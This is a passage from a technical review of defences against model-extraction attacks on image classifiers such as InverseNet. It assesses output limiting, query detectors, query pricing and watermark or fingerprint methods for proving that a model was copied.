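*InverseNet* doesn't report $s$, but its four results for 1,000 to 4,000 reconstructed inputs give a rough estimate, since the number of inputs made so little difference. Their standard deviation is between 0.3 and 0.5 points, depending on the victim. Even if $s$ were 1 point, five runs of each version would give a standard error of about 0.6 points for the difference between them, small enough to detect a 2-point gain.

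## Limiting the answers and detecting the queries

The operator of a classifier has to deal with the whole InverseNet attack, even if inversion explains only a small part of its success, and public images make up 90% of the attack's queries. The operator can reveal less in each answer, watch for accounts whose queries look like an attack, or make large numbers of queries more expensive. Gong and colleagues tested InverseNet against only two such measures, hiding the confidence scores and running a detector called PRADA. The other results below come from attacks that use extraction or inversion but not both, so they can only suggest what would happen with InverseNet.

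### Labels or confidence scores

The simplest measure is to return only the predicted class. After 10,000 queries, InverseNet's surrogates agreed with their victims as follows.

| Victim | Full scores | Labels only | Loss to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94% | 93.2% | 0.8 points |
| GTSRB | 89.3% | 86.1% | 3.2 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.8% | 75.4% | 2.4 points |

InverseNet therefore loses about 1 to 3 points when the victim hides the scores. The loss would probably be larger if the attack used all the scores. The attacker trains only the first surrogate on them, and the decoder still receives top-1 results, so the scores for more than half of the queries go unused. ActiveThief trains on the scores for every query, and it loses 13 points on CIFAR-10 at the same query budget when the victim returns only labels.

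Other attacks depend almost completely on scores. For example, Black-Box Ripper uses them in its search, and DFME and MAZE use them to estimate gradients. Hiding the scores should stop these attacks in their original form, but it probably won't give much protection against InverseNet.

Withholding the scores harms honest customers only if they use them. A clinic, for example, might send a skin image to a specialist if the classifier gives "benign" a score of 0.55, but file it if the score is 0.99. With labels only, the clinic would see "benign" in both cases.

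### Noise in the scores

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, looked for a compromise. They wanted to keep returning scores, but to distort them so that a surrogate trained on them would learn badly. Their method replaces each score $y_j$ with

$$\hat y_j = \alpha\Big(y_j - \beta\big(s(\gamma\, s^{-1}(y_j)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big)$$

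where $s$ is the sigmoid function, $\beta$ sets the amount of distortion, $\gamma$ sets its shape, and $\alpha$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

With two classes, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, scores of (0.9, 0.1) become (0.7, 0.3), and scores of (1, 0) become (0.6, 0.4). The classifier therefore reports a lower top score when the true one is 1 than when it is 0.9. A true score of about 0.67 also becomes 0.6, so a user who receives 0.6 can't tell whether the true score was 0.67 or 1. This ambiguity is deliberate because it prevents an attacker from simply reversing the formula, but it also misleads the clinic.

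With 19,200 queries, the distortion lowered the surrogate's agreement with the original model from 93% to 68% on MNIST and from 82% to 40% on CIFAR-10. The attacker had images from the same source as the victim's training data, a more favourable position than InverseNet's. The defended model's accuracy fell from 75% to 73% on CIFAR-10 and was unchanged, to the nearest point, on the other five datasets.

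Those accuracy figures make the noise look cheaper than it is. On MNIST, the distorted scores differed from the true ones by an average of 0.17 per class. Two sets of probabilities for ten classes cannot differ by more than 0.2 per class on average, so the returned scores had very little to do with the real ones. (The figure Lee and colleagues give for CIFAR-10, 0.48, is above that maximum and must be a mistake or use another scale.)

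The method doesn't always preserve the label either. With the settings in the example, a score of 0 becomes 0.40 before rescaling, while a score of 0.30 becomes only 0.38. If the classifier's top score is only 0.30, a class that scored 0 could overtake the top class. This may be why the defended CIFAR-10 model gave the same label as the original on only 85% of images. Since accuracy fell by just two points, most of the changed labels were probably wrong to begin with.

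An attacker can also ignore the scores and train on the labels. When Lee and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, the surrogate needed 19,200 queries to reach 78% agreement, compared with 4,800 with undistorted scores. Distorting the scores therefore gives about the same protection as hiding them, at least against an attacker who notices the distortion. *InverseNet* argues that such noise would not stop its attack, which already works with labels. It doesn't report a test of this, but the argument is sound as long as the noise doesn't change the labels.

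#### Noise aimed at the inversion model

In *Defending Against Model Inversion Attack by Adversarial Examples*, Wen, Yiu and Hui designed noise to disrupt the attacker's decoder instead of the surrogate. The operator trains their own inversion model on public images. Before returning an answer, the operator uses this model's gradients to find a limited change to the scores that greatly increases the model's reconstruction error. If the change would give another class the highest score, a final step raises the original class's score to keep the label the same.

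They tested it against the decoder of Yang and colleagues, which InverseNet adapts. On a classifier of 530 faces, the error of the reconstructed photographs rose almost twentyfold, from 0.0126 to 0.2453, and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 81.5%. Two earlier defences cut accuracy to 69.7% and 55.6%. On handwritten digits, the error rose about sevenfold.

When the attacker trained the decoder to withstand the noise, however, the error on faces was only 0.0271, about twice the undefended figure. The lower error is probably the better guide for an operator, because anyone who trains a decoder through the defended API will be training it on noisy scores. Wen, Yiu and Hui then retrained their own inversion model in the same way, which brought the error back up to 0.1657 but distorted the scores slightly more. They don't report how well an attacker who adapted again would do.

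The noise that Wen, Yiu and Hui add to the scores does not change the labels, so it does not affect InverseNet when the operator returns only labels. If the operator returns scores, the noise might harm a decoder trained on them. It might also harm the surrogate, as the noise of Lee and colleagues does, but Wen, Yiu and Hui leave model stealing to future work.

### Random answers for suspicious accounts

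Noise that reaches every customer has to be mild. *D-ADD* avoids this limit by returning completely random labels only to accounts whose queries look unlike the training data. This defense also works when the service returns only labels.

The operator first runs the training images through the classifier and records, for each class, the mean and covariance of the features in a late layer. For each account, the operator then keeps the features of the last 16 or 32 queries, groups them by predicted class and computes the same statistics. The distance between the training images ($r$) and the account's queries ($a$) in class $c$ is

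$$d_c = \lVert \mu_c^r - \mu_c^a \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Big[\Sigma_c^r + \Sigma_c^a - 2\big(\Sigma_c^r \Sigma_c^a\big)^{1/2}\Big]$$

With a single feature, this is just the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose that the truck class has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that an account's "truck" queries have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The distance is $4 + 0.25 = 4.25$. If 12 of the account's last 16 queries are trucks, and the other four are ships at a distance of 0.25, the account's score is

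$$\tfrac{12}{16} \times 4.25 + \tfrac{4}{16} \times 0.25 = 3.25$$

Once the score passes a threshold, the account receives random labels. Scoring queries as a group protects a customer who sends one odd picture from being wrongly flagged, and weighting the score by class protects a customer who sends only pictures of trucks.

Against an undefended CIFAR-10 victim, Knockoff Nets, DFME and DFMS (a generator-based attack that needs only labels) produced surrogates with 87% to 91% accuracy. The defence reduced this to 10% to 12%, about the rate of random guessing. Mixing 5,000 genuine CIFAR-10 images with the public images produced a surrogate with 27.5% accuracy, while using the same 5,000 images alone produced one with 70.5%.

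In the main test, three of the five defended models lost no accuracy for honest customers, and the others lost 0.28 and 0.37 points. *D-ADD* puts the worst loss below 0.1%, which its own results contradict. But these customers sent test images from the same collection as the training data. A harder test used photographs of the same kinds of object from another source. With a threshold that let 95% of these honest queries through, the detector missed 3% to 6% of the attack queries. The other 5% of honest queries would have received random labels, nine in ten of them different from the classifier's real answer. Customers have no way to notice this, which seems worse than an outright refusal in a medical or safety application.

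*D-ADD* doesn't include an inversion-based attack. Most of InverseNet's queries are photographs of the kind that Knockoff Nets sends, so the defence would probably catch many of them. But half of those photographs are high-confidence samples, whose features may lie closer to the centre of a class than those of randomly chosen images. An operator would have to test how much this affects detection.

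### What the detectors measure

D-ADD combines a detector with a particular response. An operator can also use a detector without that response, and instead refuse the query, suspend the account or ask a person to look at it.

#### Distances between queries

PRADA (Juuti et al., 2019) measures how far each new image from an account is from the nearest earlier image that the account sent and the victim put in the same class. For ordinary photographs, these distances tend to follow a normal distribution. PRADA applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a value close to 1 if the distances fit that distribution, and raises an alarm if the value is too low.

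The method of Papernot and colleagues is easy to detect this way, because it moves every pixel of an existing image by the same step $\lambda$. For an image with $n$ pixels, the distance between the old image and the new one is $\lambda\sqrt{n}$, or less if some pixels were already at the limit of their range. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, $\lambda = 0.1$ gives a distance of 2.8. A large share of the distances are therefore the same, so their distribution looks nothing like a bell curve.

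In *InverseNet*'s test, the queries from the Papernot method were far from normal and PRADA flagged them, while InverseNet's queries stayed close to normal. This is the only test of a detector on InverseNet's queries in the work discussed here, and it is weak evidence because it consists of a plot with no alarm rate, threshold or repeated runs. The plot also shows little about the reconstructed inputs, since nine in ten of the queries were public images, which PRADA was never good at detecting. The reconstructed inputs are altered copies of a few pictures, so their distances could look different if an operator examined them separately.

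#### Features inside the classifier

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, compare a query with the training data at several layers of the network. For each class, the operator chooses some training images that the classifier labels with high confidence, called anchors. When the classifier assigns a query $x$ to class $c$, the detector computes its distance from every anchor $x_{c,j}$ of that class at every chosen layer $l$:

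$$I_j^l = \lVert F^l(x) - F^l(x_{c,j}) \rVert_2$$

With 100 anchors and five layers, this gives 500 numbers for each query. A small neural network, trained on the operator's images and outside images, uses these numbers to classify the query as normal or abnormal. If it classifies too many queries in a batch of 50 or 500 as abnormal, the detector raises an alarm.

#### Reconstruction error

Xie, Zhang and colleagues, in *SAME*, presented a detector in 2024 that uses reconstruction for defence. The operator trains a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild an image with parts of it hidden, on the classifier's training data. It should rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The operator also trains a second classifier $F_{\text{aux}}$ on the rebuilt images. If $\hat x$ is the rebuilt version of the query $x$, the suspicion score is

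$$S(x) = \alpha \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + (1 - \alpha)\lVert f(x) - F_{\text{aux}}(\hat x) \rVert^2$$

The first term detects unfamiliar images. The second is meant to detect adversarial examples, which differ so little from real images that the autoencoder rebuilds them well. A classifier tends to give different predictions for an adversarial example and its rebuilt version.

#### The direction of a sequence

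Thesia and Suthar proposed a detector together with DiMEx, their attack that searches the latent space of an image generator. The detector, called the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble (HSE), first checks whether several smaller models, each trained on part of the data, agree with the main classifier about a query. It then checks whether an account's recent queries are moving in a consistent direction, as they might during a search. If $h_t$ is the feature vector of query $t$ and $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ is the step from the previous query, the detector averages the cosine similarity of consecutive steps:

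$$\cos(v_t, v_{t+1}) = \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t \rVert\, \lVert v_{t+1} \rVert}$$

Thesia and Suthar expect this to be about 0 for ordinary customers, whose queries they treat as independent. But for independent queries it should be around −0.5, because an unusual image pulls the sequence one way and the next image usually brings it back. If the features have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected product of two consecutive steps is $-\sigma^2$ and the expected squared length of a step is $2\sigma^2$, so the ratio is −0.5. This would make a search stand out more clearly, but it also means that an operator should set the threshold from real traffic. A customer who uploads successive frames of a video could easily produce a steady drift.

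#### The likelihood of an image

Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, estimate how probable each query is under the distribution of legitimate inputs. They developed the method to protect systems that detect intrusions in energy networks, but tested it on CIFAR-10. The operator trains a flow model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic inputs by moving each point along a smooth path. Running the path backwards from a query $x$ leads to a noise point $z_0$, and the log-likelihood of the query is

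$$\log p(x) = \log q(z_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot u(z_t, t)\, dt$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of the noise, and $u$ is the speed and direction in which the flow moves the point $z_t$ at time $t$. The first term is high if $z_0$ is a typical noise point. The integral corrects for how much the flow spreads the points out or squeezes them together along the way. The operator blocks queries whose likelihood falls below a threshold.

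#### Access and history

The table shows what each of these designs requires of the operator and whether the studies cited here report any test of it against inversion-based extraction.

| Detector | Access needed | History needed per account | Test on inversion-based queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Queries and predicted classes | All earlier queries | InverseNet, without an alarm rate |
| D-ADD | Training images, internal features | Last 16 or 32 queries | None |
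| FDINet | Training images, internal features, outside images | Batches of 50 to 500 queries | None |
| SAME | Training images, the classifier's scores | None | None |
| HSE | Training images, internal features, extra models | A window of recent queries | None; tested on DiMEx, which looks for uncertain images |
| FlowGuard | Training images or similar data | None | None |

Yao and colleagues call InverseNet a "hybrid" of other attacks and leave it out because they test the kinds of attack it combines. This is reasonable for the public images but less convincing for the reconstructed inputs, because a blurred average of many photographs resembles neither a photograph nor the output of DFME's generator. SAME and FlowGuard could either flag such an image or miss it. It looks unlike the training data, but it also contains little detail for an autoencoder to reconstruct incorrectly, and Schwarzer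 and colleagues note that generative models sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

Published CIFAR-10 results for the same detectors differ widely. In the table, "photographs" refers to Knockoff Nets, and "generated images" refers to DFME, MAZE or DisGUIDE.

| Detector and testers | Photographs caught | Generated images caught | Honest traffic flagged |
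|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, Yao and colleagues | 28% | 30% | 36% |
| PRADA, Schwarzer and colleagues | Not tested | 83% to 84% | 0% |
| FDINet, Yao and colleagues | 80% | 100% | 2% to 4% |
| FDINet, Schwarzer and colleagues | Not tested | 55% to 100% | 53% |
| SAME, Xie and colleagues | 95% | 95% | 44% for photographs, 13% for generated images |
| FlowGuard, Schwarzer and colleagues | Not tested | 97% to 100% | 17% |

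The first row uses batches of 500 queries and the third uses batches of 50. In tests by Yao and colleagues, PRADA flagged honest customers more often than it flagged Knockoff Nets, and with batches of 50 it flagged nothing. With batches of 500, it flagged every batch of adversarial examples, so it remains useful against the kind of attack it was built to detect.

FDINet's results worsened the most when other researchers tested it. Schwarzer and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 53%, up from at most 4% in the original test, and found that FDINet did no better than chance against MAZE. They were promoting a rival detector and ran each test once, with 200 attack queries and 200 legitimate ones. But the original test also favored FDINet. For CIFAR-10, traffic signs and skin images, Yao and colleagues trained the detector on different images from the same outside collections that the simulated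 attackers used. A real operator would have to guess which collection an attacker might choose.

Xie and colleagues report how many honest queries SAME flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of attack queries. On MNIST it worked well, flagging 1.3% of honest queries when tested against Knockoff Nets. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 44%, which is far too many for a service that refuses suspicious queries. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss more attack queries.

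HSE is absent from the table because Thesia and Suthar report no false-alarm rate. In their own test on CIFAR-10, DiMEx succeeded 84.9% of the time without a defence, 61.2% with PRADA and 21.6% with HSE. Most of HSE's effect came from its check on direction, which lowered the rate to 41.2% by itself. The classifier's accuracy for honest customers dropped by 1.4 points, and each query took 14.2 milliseconds instead of 12.4. However, Thesia and Suthar don't define "success", and the 84.9% matches none of the agreement figures they give for DiMEx on that dataset. HSE looks for a step-by-step search, which Black-Box Ripper performs. InverseNet instead sends images in batches chosen beforehand, so this test is weak evidence of how well HSE would detect it.

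#### The effect of rare attacks

False alarms would matter more on a real service than in these tests, because half of the test queries came from attackers and real attacks are presumably rare. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 queries belong to an attack. At FlowGuard's measured rates, the operator would block about 97 of those 100, along with 17% of the 9,900 legitimate queries, or 1,683. About 95% of the blocked queries would be legitimate.

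Judging accounts instead of single queries would help a great deal. Out of 50 queries, an honest account would have 8 or 9 flagged on average and an attacker about 48, so a threshold of 30 would separate them easily. But in practice false alarms are likely to cluster. A customer with a poor camera might have most of their images flagged while others have none. The operator must also be able to tell which accounts belong together. When Schwarzer and colleagues divided the attack among 100 accounts, PRADA's detection rate fell to zero, while FlowGuard's stayed the same because it judges each query alone.

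FDINet includes a test that compares queries from different accounts to detect whether the accounts are cooperating. It was right about more than 91% of pairs, but Yao and colleagues gave it 50,000 queries from each account. InverseNet's largest budget is 30,000 queries in total, so the test would not have enough data to work as reported.

#### Stopping the attack before inversion

An attacker using InverseNet sends all the public images before the first reconstructed input, so an operator who recognises the public ones within the first few hundred queries can end the attack before the inversion model exists. A detector's response to the reconstructed inputs would then hardly matter, and the detector's results on Knockoff Nets would be the most relevant ones available.

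InverseNet's queries to the traffic-sign classifier should be fairly easy to detect. FDINet caught all of the Knockoff Nets batches on GTSRB without false alarms, even though the attacker in that test sent pictures of other traffic signs. InverseNet sends ImageNet photographs, most of which contain no traffic sign.

Detection would be much harder for a service like the image-moderation API that Gong and colleagues attacked, because the attacker collected images of exactly the kind that customers send. Detectors that look for unfamiliar images would have little basis for telling the attacker's queries from the customers'. *D-ADD* openly states the underlying assumption that honest queries, on the whole, resemble the training data more than the attacker's do.

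### Raising the price of queries

An operator who can't tell attackers from customers can still make large numbers of queries expensive, but InverseNet uses so few that ordinary fees don't make it expensive. Lee and colleagues put the price of image classification in 2018 at roughly $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries, so 10,000 queries would have cost $10 to $100, while DFME's 20 million would have cost $20,000 to $200,000. A cap on each customer's queries would likewise rule out DFME but do little against InverseNet, whose agreement on CIFAR-10 falls by only about three points when its budget is cut from 30,000 queries to 10,000.

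#### Limits on information

*InverseNet* suggests that the operator limit how much a customer can learn rather than how many queries they send. Following a 2018 proposal by Kesarwani and colleagues, the operator would train a proxy model for each customer on that customer's queries and the classifier's answers. Once the proxy matched the classifier too closely on a validation set, the operator would refuse further queries. In principle, this defense covers reconstructed inputs as well as any other kind, because it measures how closely a model trained on the answers can copy the classifier. Gong and colleagues didn't test it, and they point out that training a model for every customer takes a lot of computation.

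Yao and colleagues tested this measure on six other attacks, with discouraging results. The proxy matched the classifier well when it trained on honest customers' queries, but poorly when it trained on queries from DFME and DaST, which both generate their own images. A limit based on this measure would therefore cut off honest customers before these attackers.

This problem seems hard to avoid. A hospital that sends 20,000 real scans and stores the answers has the best material for a copy, even if it never intends to make one. The proxy can also underestimate an attacker who trains a better surrogate. With the same number of queries, InverseNet's agreement on CIFAR-10 varied by 12 points between two similar surrogate architectures.

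#### Proof of work

Dziedzic and colleagues require the customer's computer to solve a puzzle before the server releases the classifier's true answer. The server sends a string of characters, and the computer has to find an ending that makes the string's hash, a number that a standard function computes from it, begin with $k$ zeros in binary. The only way to find one is trial and error, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average. Each extra zero doubles the work, but the server can check the solution with a single calculation.

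The difficulty depends on how much each customer's queries have revealed so far. To estimate this, the operator trains a group of "teacher" models on separate parts of the training data and has them vote on each query. If the winning class $i^*$ has $n_{i^*}$ votes, the estimate uses the probability that random noise of size $\sigma$ in the vote counts would change the winner:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq i^*} \operatorname{erfc}\left(\frac{n_{i^*} - n_i}{2\sigma}\right)$$

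Here $\operatorname{erfc}$ is the complementary error function, which falls quickly towards zero as its argument grows. With 100 teachers, two classes and $\sigma = 10$, a vote of 90 to 10 gives a probability of less than one in a hundred million, and a vote of 55 to 45 gives 24%. The query with the closer vote places a much greater burden on the customer, because the teachers tend to disagree about images that are unlike the training data or close to a boundary.

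Dziedzic and colleagues report that this defence increased the computation needed for attacks by a factor of up to 100, and less than doubled it for honest customers. The server stores only one number for each customer, but it must recognise customers when they return. The honest customers in the experiments again sent images from the training distribution, so customers with more unusual images would have to do more computation.

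None of the listed attacks uses inversion, so the factor of 100 may not apply to attacks that do. InverseNet uses 45% of its budget on images far from the first surrogate's boundaries. If the teachers also agree about those images, the cost will build up more slowly than it does for attacks that select uncertain images. Whether they agree depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the teachers, and none of these studies has measured it.

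The small query budget limits how much puzzles can slow the attack. On one machine, a one-second puzzle for each query would add 231 days to an attack with 20 million queries, but less than three hours to one with 10,000. Even 100-second puzzles would add less than twelve days to InverseNet's attack.

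## Proving that a model was copied

If an attack gets past these defences, the owner may later find a rival service that behaves much like their own. High agreement between the two models doesn't prove copying on its own, because two independently trained classifiers that are each right on 95% of test images must agree on at least 90% of them. That is more than any of InverseNet's surrogates reached on CIFAR-10. To prove copying, the owner has to find behaviour that a copy would share but an independent model would not.

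### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is identifying behaviour that the owner plants in a model. The owner chooses secret inputs, such as photographs stamped with the word "TEST", gives them a wrong label and adds them to the training data. A fingerprint uses behaviour the model already has. The owner searches for inputs, often adversarial examples close to a decision boundary, that their model labels differently from independently trained ones. Fingerprinting leaves the model unchanged, so it does not reduce accuracy, whereas watermarking can.

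Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe a procedure that covers both. Before any dispute, the owner puts the secret inputs and their labels in a timestamped commitment, a sealed record that nobody can alter later. A judge then sends the $n$ secret inputs $x_i$ to the suspect model $F$ and computes the share that receive the recorded labels $y_i$:

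$$M(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[F(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

The judge accepts the claim if this share exceeds a threshold for both the owner's model and the suspect's, and if the owner's record is older than any the suspect can produce. The judge needs only query access to the suspect model.

A lower threshold catches more copies but also wrongly flags more independent models. Suppose three independent models match 4%, 8% and 12% of the recorded labels, and three surrogates extracted from the owner's model match 60%, 75% and 90%. The judge could set the threshold at the highest independent result (12%), the lowest surrogate result (60%) or the average of all six (41.5%). A suspect that matches 40% would be judged a copy under the first rule but not under the other two. Liu and colleagues consider the average the most sensible choice in practice.

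Many fingerprints are designed to identify direct copies of a model, not surrogates made by extraction. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) requires a fingerprint to keep working after a pirate modifies the model without hurting its performance, but that pirate starts with an unauthorised copy of the model. A surrogate is harder to identify because the attacker trains it separately, so it needn't share any of the victim's parameters.

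### Why reconstructed inputs can weaken the evidence

A surrogate learns about the victim only from the inputs the attacker sends. If none of them resemble the secret inputs, the surrogate may never learn the planted answers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *DeepTracer* with the "TEST" watermark on CIFAR-10. The victim gave the planted label to 99.2% of the stamped images, but a Knockoff Nets copy gave it to only 8.0%, barely more than the 6.4% for a model that never had the watermark.

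InverseNet's reconstructed inputs should carry even less of the watermark, since its decoder is trained on public images without the stamp. Other inversion methods could occasionally reconstruct the stamp, because it strongly raises the victim's score for one class.

Fingerprints depend on the exact position of the decision boundary, which typical images do little to determine. Suppose each image is a number from 0 to 1, and the victim's label changes from "cat" to "dog" at 0.56. Most independent models switch near 0.50, so an image at 0.55 makes a good fingerprint because the victim labels it a cat and the others label it a dog. A surrogate trained only on reconstructed inputs at 0.1 and 0.9 could switch anywhere in between. If it switches near 0.50, it will label the fingerprint a dog and look independent. Training it on public images from across the whole range, labelled by the victim,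 would move its boundary towards 0.56.

InverseNet's attacker queries the victim mostly with public images, so the surrogate may keep more of the victim's fingerprint than one trained only on reconstructed inputs, but none of the studies discussed here has tested this.

DAWN, one of the watermarks that Liu and colleagues survey, avoids the problem of unfamiliar secret inputs. The API returns wrong labels for a small fraction of each customer's queries, and those queries become the secret inputs. In principle, DAWN could mark reconstructed inputs as easily as photographs, but honest customers also receive some wrong labels.

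### IPRemover

*IPRemover* (Zong, Chow and colleagues, 2024) is a single attack designed to defeat both watermarks and fingerprints. The attacker reconstructs training images from the victim model, trains a new model on them from scratch, and then improves it using the victim's scores while limiting how closely it imitates the victim. The attacker trains a new model because patching a copied one at particular points won't work without knowing which inputs the owner has recorded. The main version uses no real images.

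Zong and colleagues' most detailed test used MetaFinger, a fingerprint made of noisy images that the protected model classifies correctly but other models often don't. The victim was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 90.9% accuracy that got all 100 fingerprint images right. They set the threshold for identifying a copy at 62%, the highest score from a model that wasn't copied over three runs.

| Images used to train the copy | Copy's accuracy | Fingerprint images matched | Copies detected |
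|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, with the victim's scores | 85.3% | 85.3% | 3 of 3 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, with the victim's scores | 89.4% | 98.7% | 3 of 3 |
| Inverted images only | 83.0% | 44.3% | 0 of 3 |
| Inverted images and 5% of the real training data | 87.4% | 33.0% | 0 of 3 |

The real training data made the copy both more accurate and less like the victim.

Zong and colleagues then tested the version without real data against five other defences. In the next table, a result above the threshold means the defence detected the copy. DeepJudge measures a distance instead, so it detects a copy when the result is below the threshold.

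| Defence | CIFAR-10: threshold | CIFAR-10: copies | GTSRB: threshold | GTSRB: copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard (fingerprint) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| DeepJudge (fingerprint) | 0.326 | 0.426 | 0.133 | 0.271 |
| Entangled watermark | 10% | 5.2% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Frontier stitching (watermark) | 87% | 84% | 77% | 68.3% |
| Cosine watermark | 8.0 | 1.9 | Not tested | Not tested |

The copies escaped detection in nine of ten tests, counting MetaFinger; the exception was IPGuard on traffic signs. Zong and colleagues discount that result because a threshold so close to zero would be unreliable and because they had only two innocent models to set it with. More innocent models could have raised the threshold, but IPGuard did catch the copies under the rule they chose. Frontier stitching came within three points of catching them on CIFAR-10. The copies were also 7 to 10 points less accurate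 than their victims on CIFAR-10 and about 6 points less accurate on GTSRB.

These results don't carry over directly to attacks through an API, because the attacker had the victim's parameters. The inversion needs gradients through the victim and statistics stored in its internal layers, and an API returns neither. An API attacker could extract a surrogate first and invert that, but the surrogate would be an imperfect copy. The earlier experiments with surrogates trained only on reconstructed inputs give little reason to expect an accurate result.

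The copies in the first two rows of the MetaFinger table are closer to what an API attack would produce, since they learned from the victim's scores for unrelated images. MetaFinger detected all six. That is encouraging for owners who return scores, though hard labels may transfer less of the fingerprint. Zong and colleagues also left out DAWN because someone who holds the model can remove it, which an API attacker can't do.

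### Two defences based on inversion

Zong and colleagues argue that an owner would have no claim against a model trained from scratch on inverted images alone, because no method could show where the images came from. It is unclear whether a court would agree. Some of the same researchers later proposed a method for tracing such images in *Detecting Generative Model Inversion Attacks for Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Zong and colleagues, 2025). Their classifier, InverseDataInspector, judges whether data came from inverting a particular model. It combines features of the data with features of the victim model, so it looks for a link between the two rather than just for artificial images.

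The owner needs the suspect's training data, which Yu and colleagues expect the owner to obtain through the courts. Their abstract reports "high performance", including on inversion methods that the classifier had not seen in training, but it gives no detection or false-accusation rates and does not mention attackers who adapt to evade detection. Such an attacker could hand over a different dataset. A judge could check the disclosed data by training a model on it and comparing that model with the suspect's, though two honest training runs also produce somewhat different models.

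InverseNet would be a difficult case for this detector because its few reconstructed inputs may be little more than averages of the attacker's own public images, with few features that link them to the victim.

*Inversion-Guided Defense* (2024) examines the suspect model's outputs instead of its training data. A decoder turns the outputs back into inputs, and metrics computed from the results determine whether the model is legitimate. Decoding is meant to reveal patterns that are hard to see in the outputs themselves. Unlike a watermark, the method doesn't require the owner to retrain the victim. It also uses ordinary examples, because attackers may be able to defeat fingerprints based on adversarial examples by training the copy to resist them.

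The abstract reports tests against "diverse model stealing attacks" but gives no rates and doesn't mention reconstructed inputs. It describes other methods as weak against adaptive attackers but doesn't report testing its own method against them. The method probably needs the suspect model's scores, because a decoder given only hard labels can return just one picture per class, which leaves few patterns to examine. If so, a thief could weaken the test by returning only labels.

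### DeepTracer

DeepTracer is a watermark designed to survive extraction. Its secret inputs come from the victim's task, so the attacker's model should learn the watermark along with the ordinary classes. On CIFAR-10, each secret input is a collage of an airplane, a cat, a horse and a truck, and the victim is trained to label it a frog. The owner chooses four classes that together represent the victim's feature space well, and a label that an unmarked model is unlikely to give. During training, an extra loss term brings the features of the collages closer to those of real frogs.

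The owner then extracts a surrogate from the victim and keeps the 2,000 collages that work best on the surrogate, excluding any that an unmarked model also classifies as frogs. To test a suspect model, the owner needs only its labels for these collages. The owner counts the suspect as stolen if it classifies more than 20% of them as frogs. The table shows how much of the watermark survived in copies of the CIFAR-10 victim.

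| Attack | Victim's answers | Copy's accuracy | Collages called frogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot method | Scores | 66.3% | 82.1% |
| Papernot method | Labels | 58.0% | 77.1% |
| Knockoff Nets | Scores | 75.9% | 98.8% |
| Knockoff Nets | Labels | 67.0% | 74.7% |
| DFME | Scores | 25.9% | 100% |
| DFME | Labels | 16.7% | 97.2% |

None of the listed attacks uses reconstructed inputs. DFME comes closest because it generates its own queries, but its copies were too inaccurate to be worth making.

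Another experiment suggests that queries resembling the training data may transfer less of the watermark. When the attacker used CIFAR-10 images, the copy classified 83.5% of the collages as frogs, compared with over 99% for three other collections of photographs. InverseNet is designed to produce queries that resemble the training data, but 83.5% is still far above the threshold.

A small query budget is a bigger concern. With Knockoff Nets, the copy classified 31.5% of the collages as frogs after 200,000 queries and more than 90% after a million. Yang, Chen and colleagues call 200,000 a small budget, but it is almost seven times InverseNet's largest. They may be counting repeated queries, because their largest budget, 40 million, far exceeds the number of images in the collections they used. Even if they are, a surrogate trained on 10,000 answers might not learn enough of the watermark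 to reach 20%.

Yang, Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew part of the secret. One attacker knew how the owner made the collages and which four classes they contained, and fine-tuned the copy to unlearn the collages. The copy still classified 27.1% of them as frogs, which leaves a margin of only seven percentage points.

False accusations appear to be rare. In nine kinds of unmarked or differently marked CIFAR-10 models, the average share of collages called frogs was at most 7.6%, and no model exceeded 20%. The paper also calculates that an innocent model would almost never be accused, even if it had a 10% chance of calling each collage a frog. But this calculation assumes that the 2,000 answers are independent, and the collages are all alike, so a model that mistakes one for a frog is likely to mistake many others. The measured results are therefore better evidence.

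*Class-feature Watermark* (2025) reports that its newer removal attack cut the success rates of existing watermarks by at least 88.79%. The paper also proposes a watermark that uses an extra class made of images from outside the victim's task. Extracted models still gave the planted answer at least 70.15% of the time after the removal attack. DeepTracer was tested against fine-tuning, pruning and several other removal methods, but not this one.

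### False claims and missing evidence

An owner may also accuse someone falsely. Liu and colleagues showed that an accuser can record adversarial examples that fool many models, including models that nobody has trained yet. The timestamp is genuine, and the suspect model gives the recorded answers even though it isn't a copy. Such false claims succeeded against all five ownership schemes the team tested, using models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and the model behind Amazon's Rekognition API.

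A judge can test for a false claim of copying by sending the secret inputs to several independently trained models, which should not give the recorded answers. This requires suitable models, and the accuser must not be able to influence which ones are chosen. *FIT-Print* (2025) instead makes false claims harder by using a specified target pattern for the fingerprint. Attempts to overwrite or unlearn this fingerprint by fine-tuning the model failed, but they start with a copy of the model rather than building one from queries.

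If a suspect model matches the owner's model on inputs that the owner kept secret, and independently trained models don't, the owner has strong evidence that the suspect model derives from theirs. The match doesn't show whether its developer used the API, a leaked file or a copy bought from someone else. A failed match doesn't prove that the model is independent, as IPRemover demonstrates. If the attacker uses the surrogate only in private, for example to make adversarial examples, the owner has no model to test.

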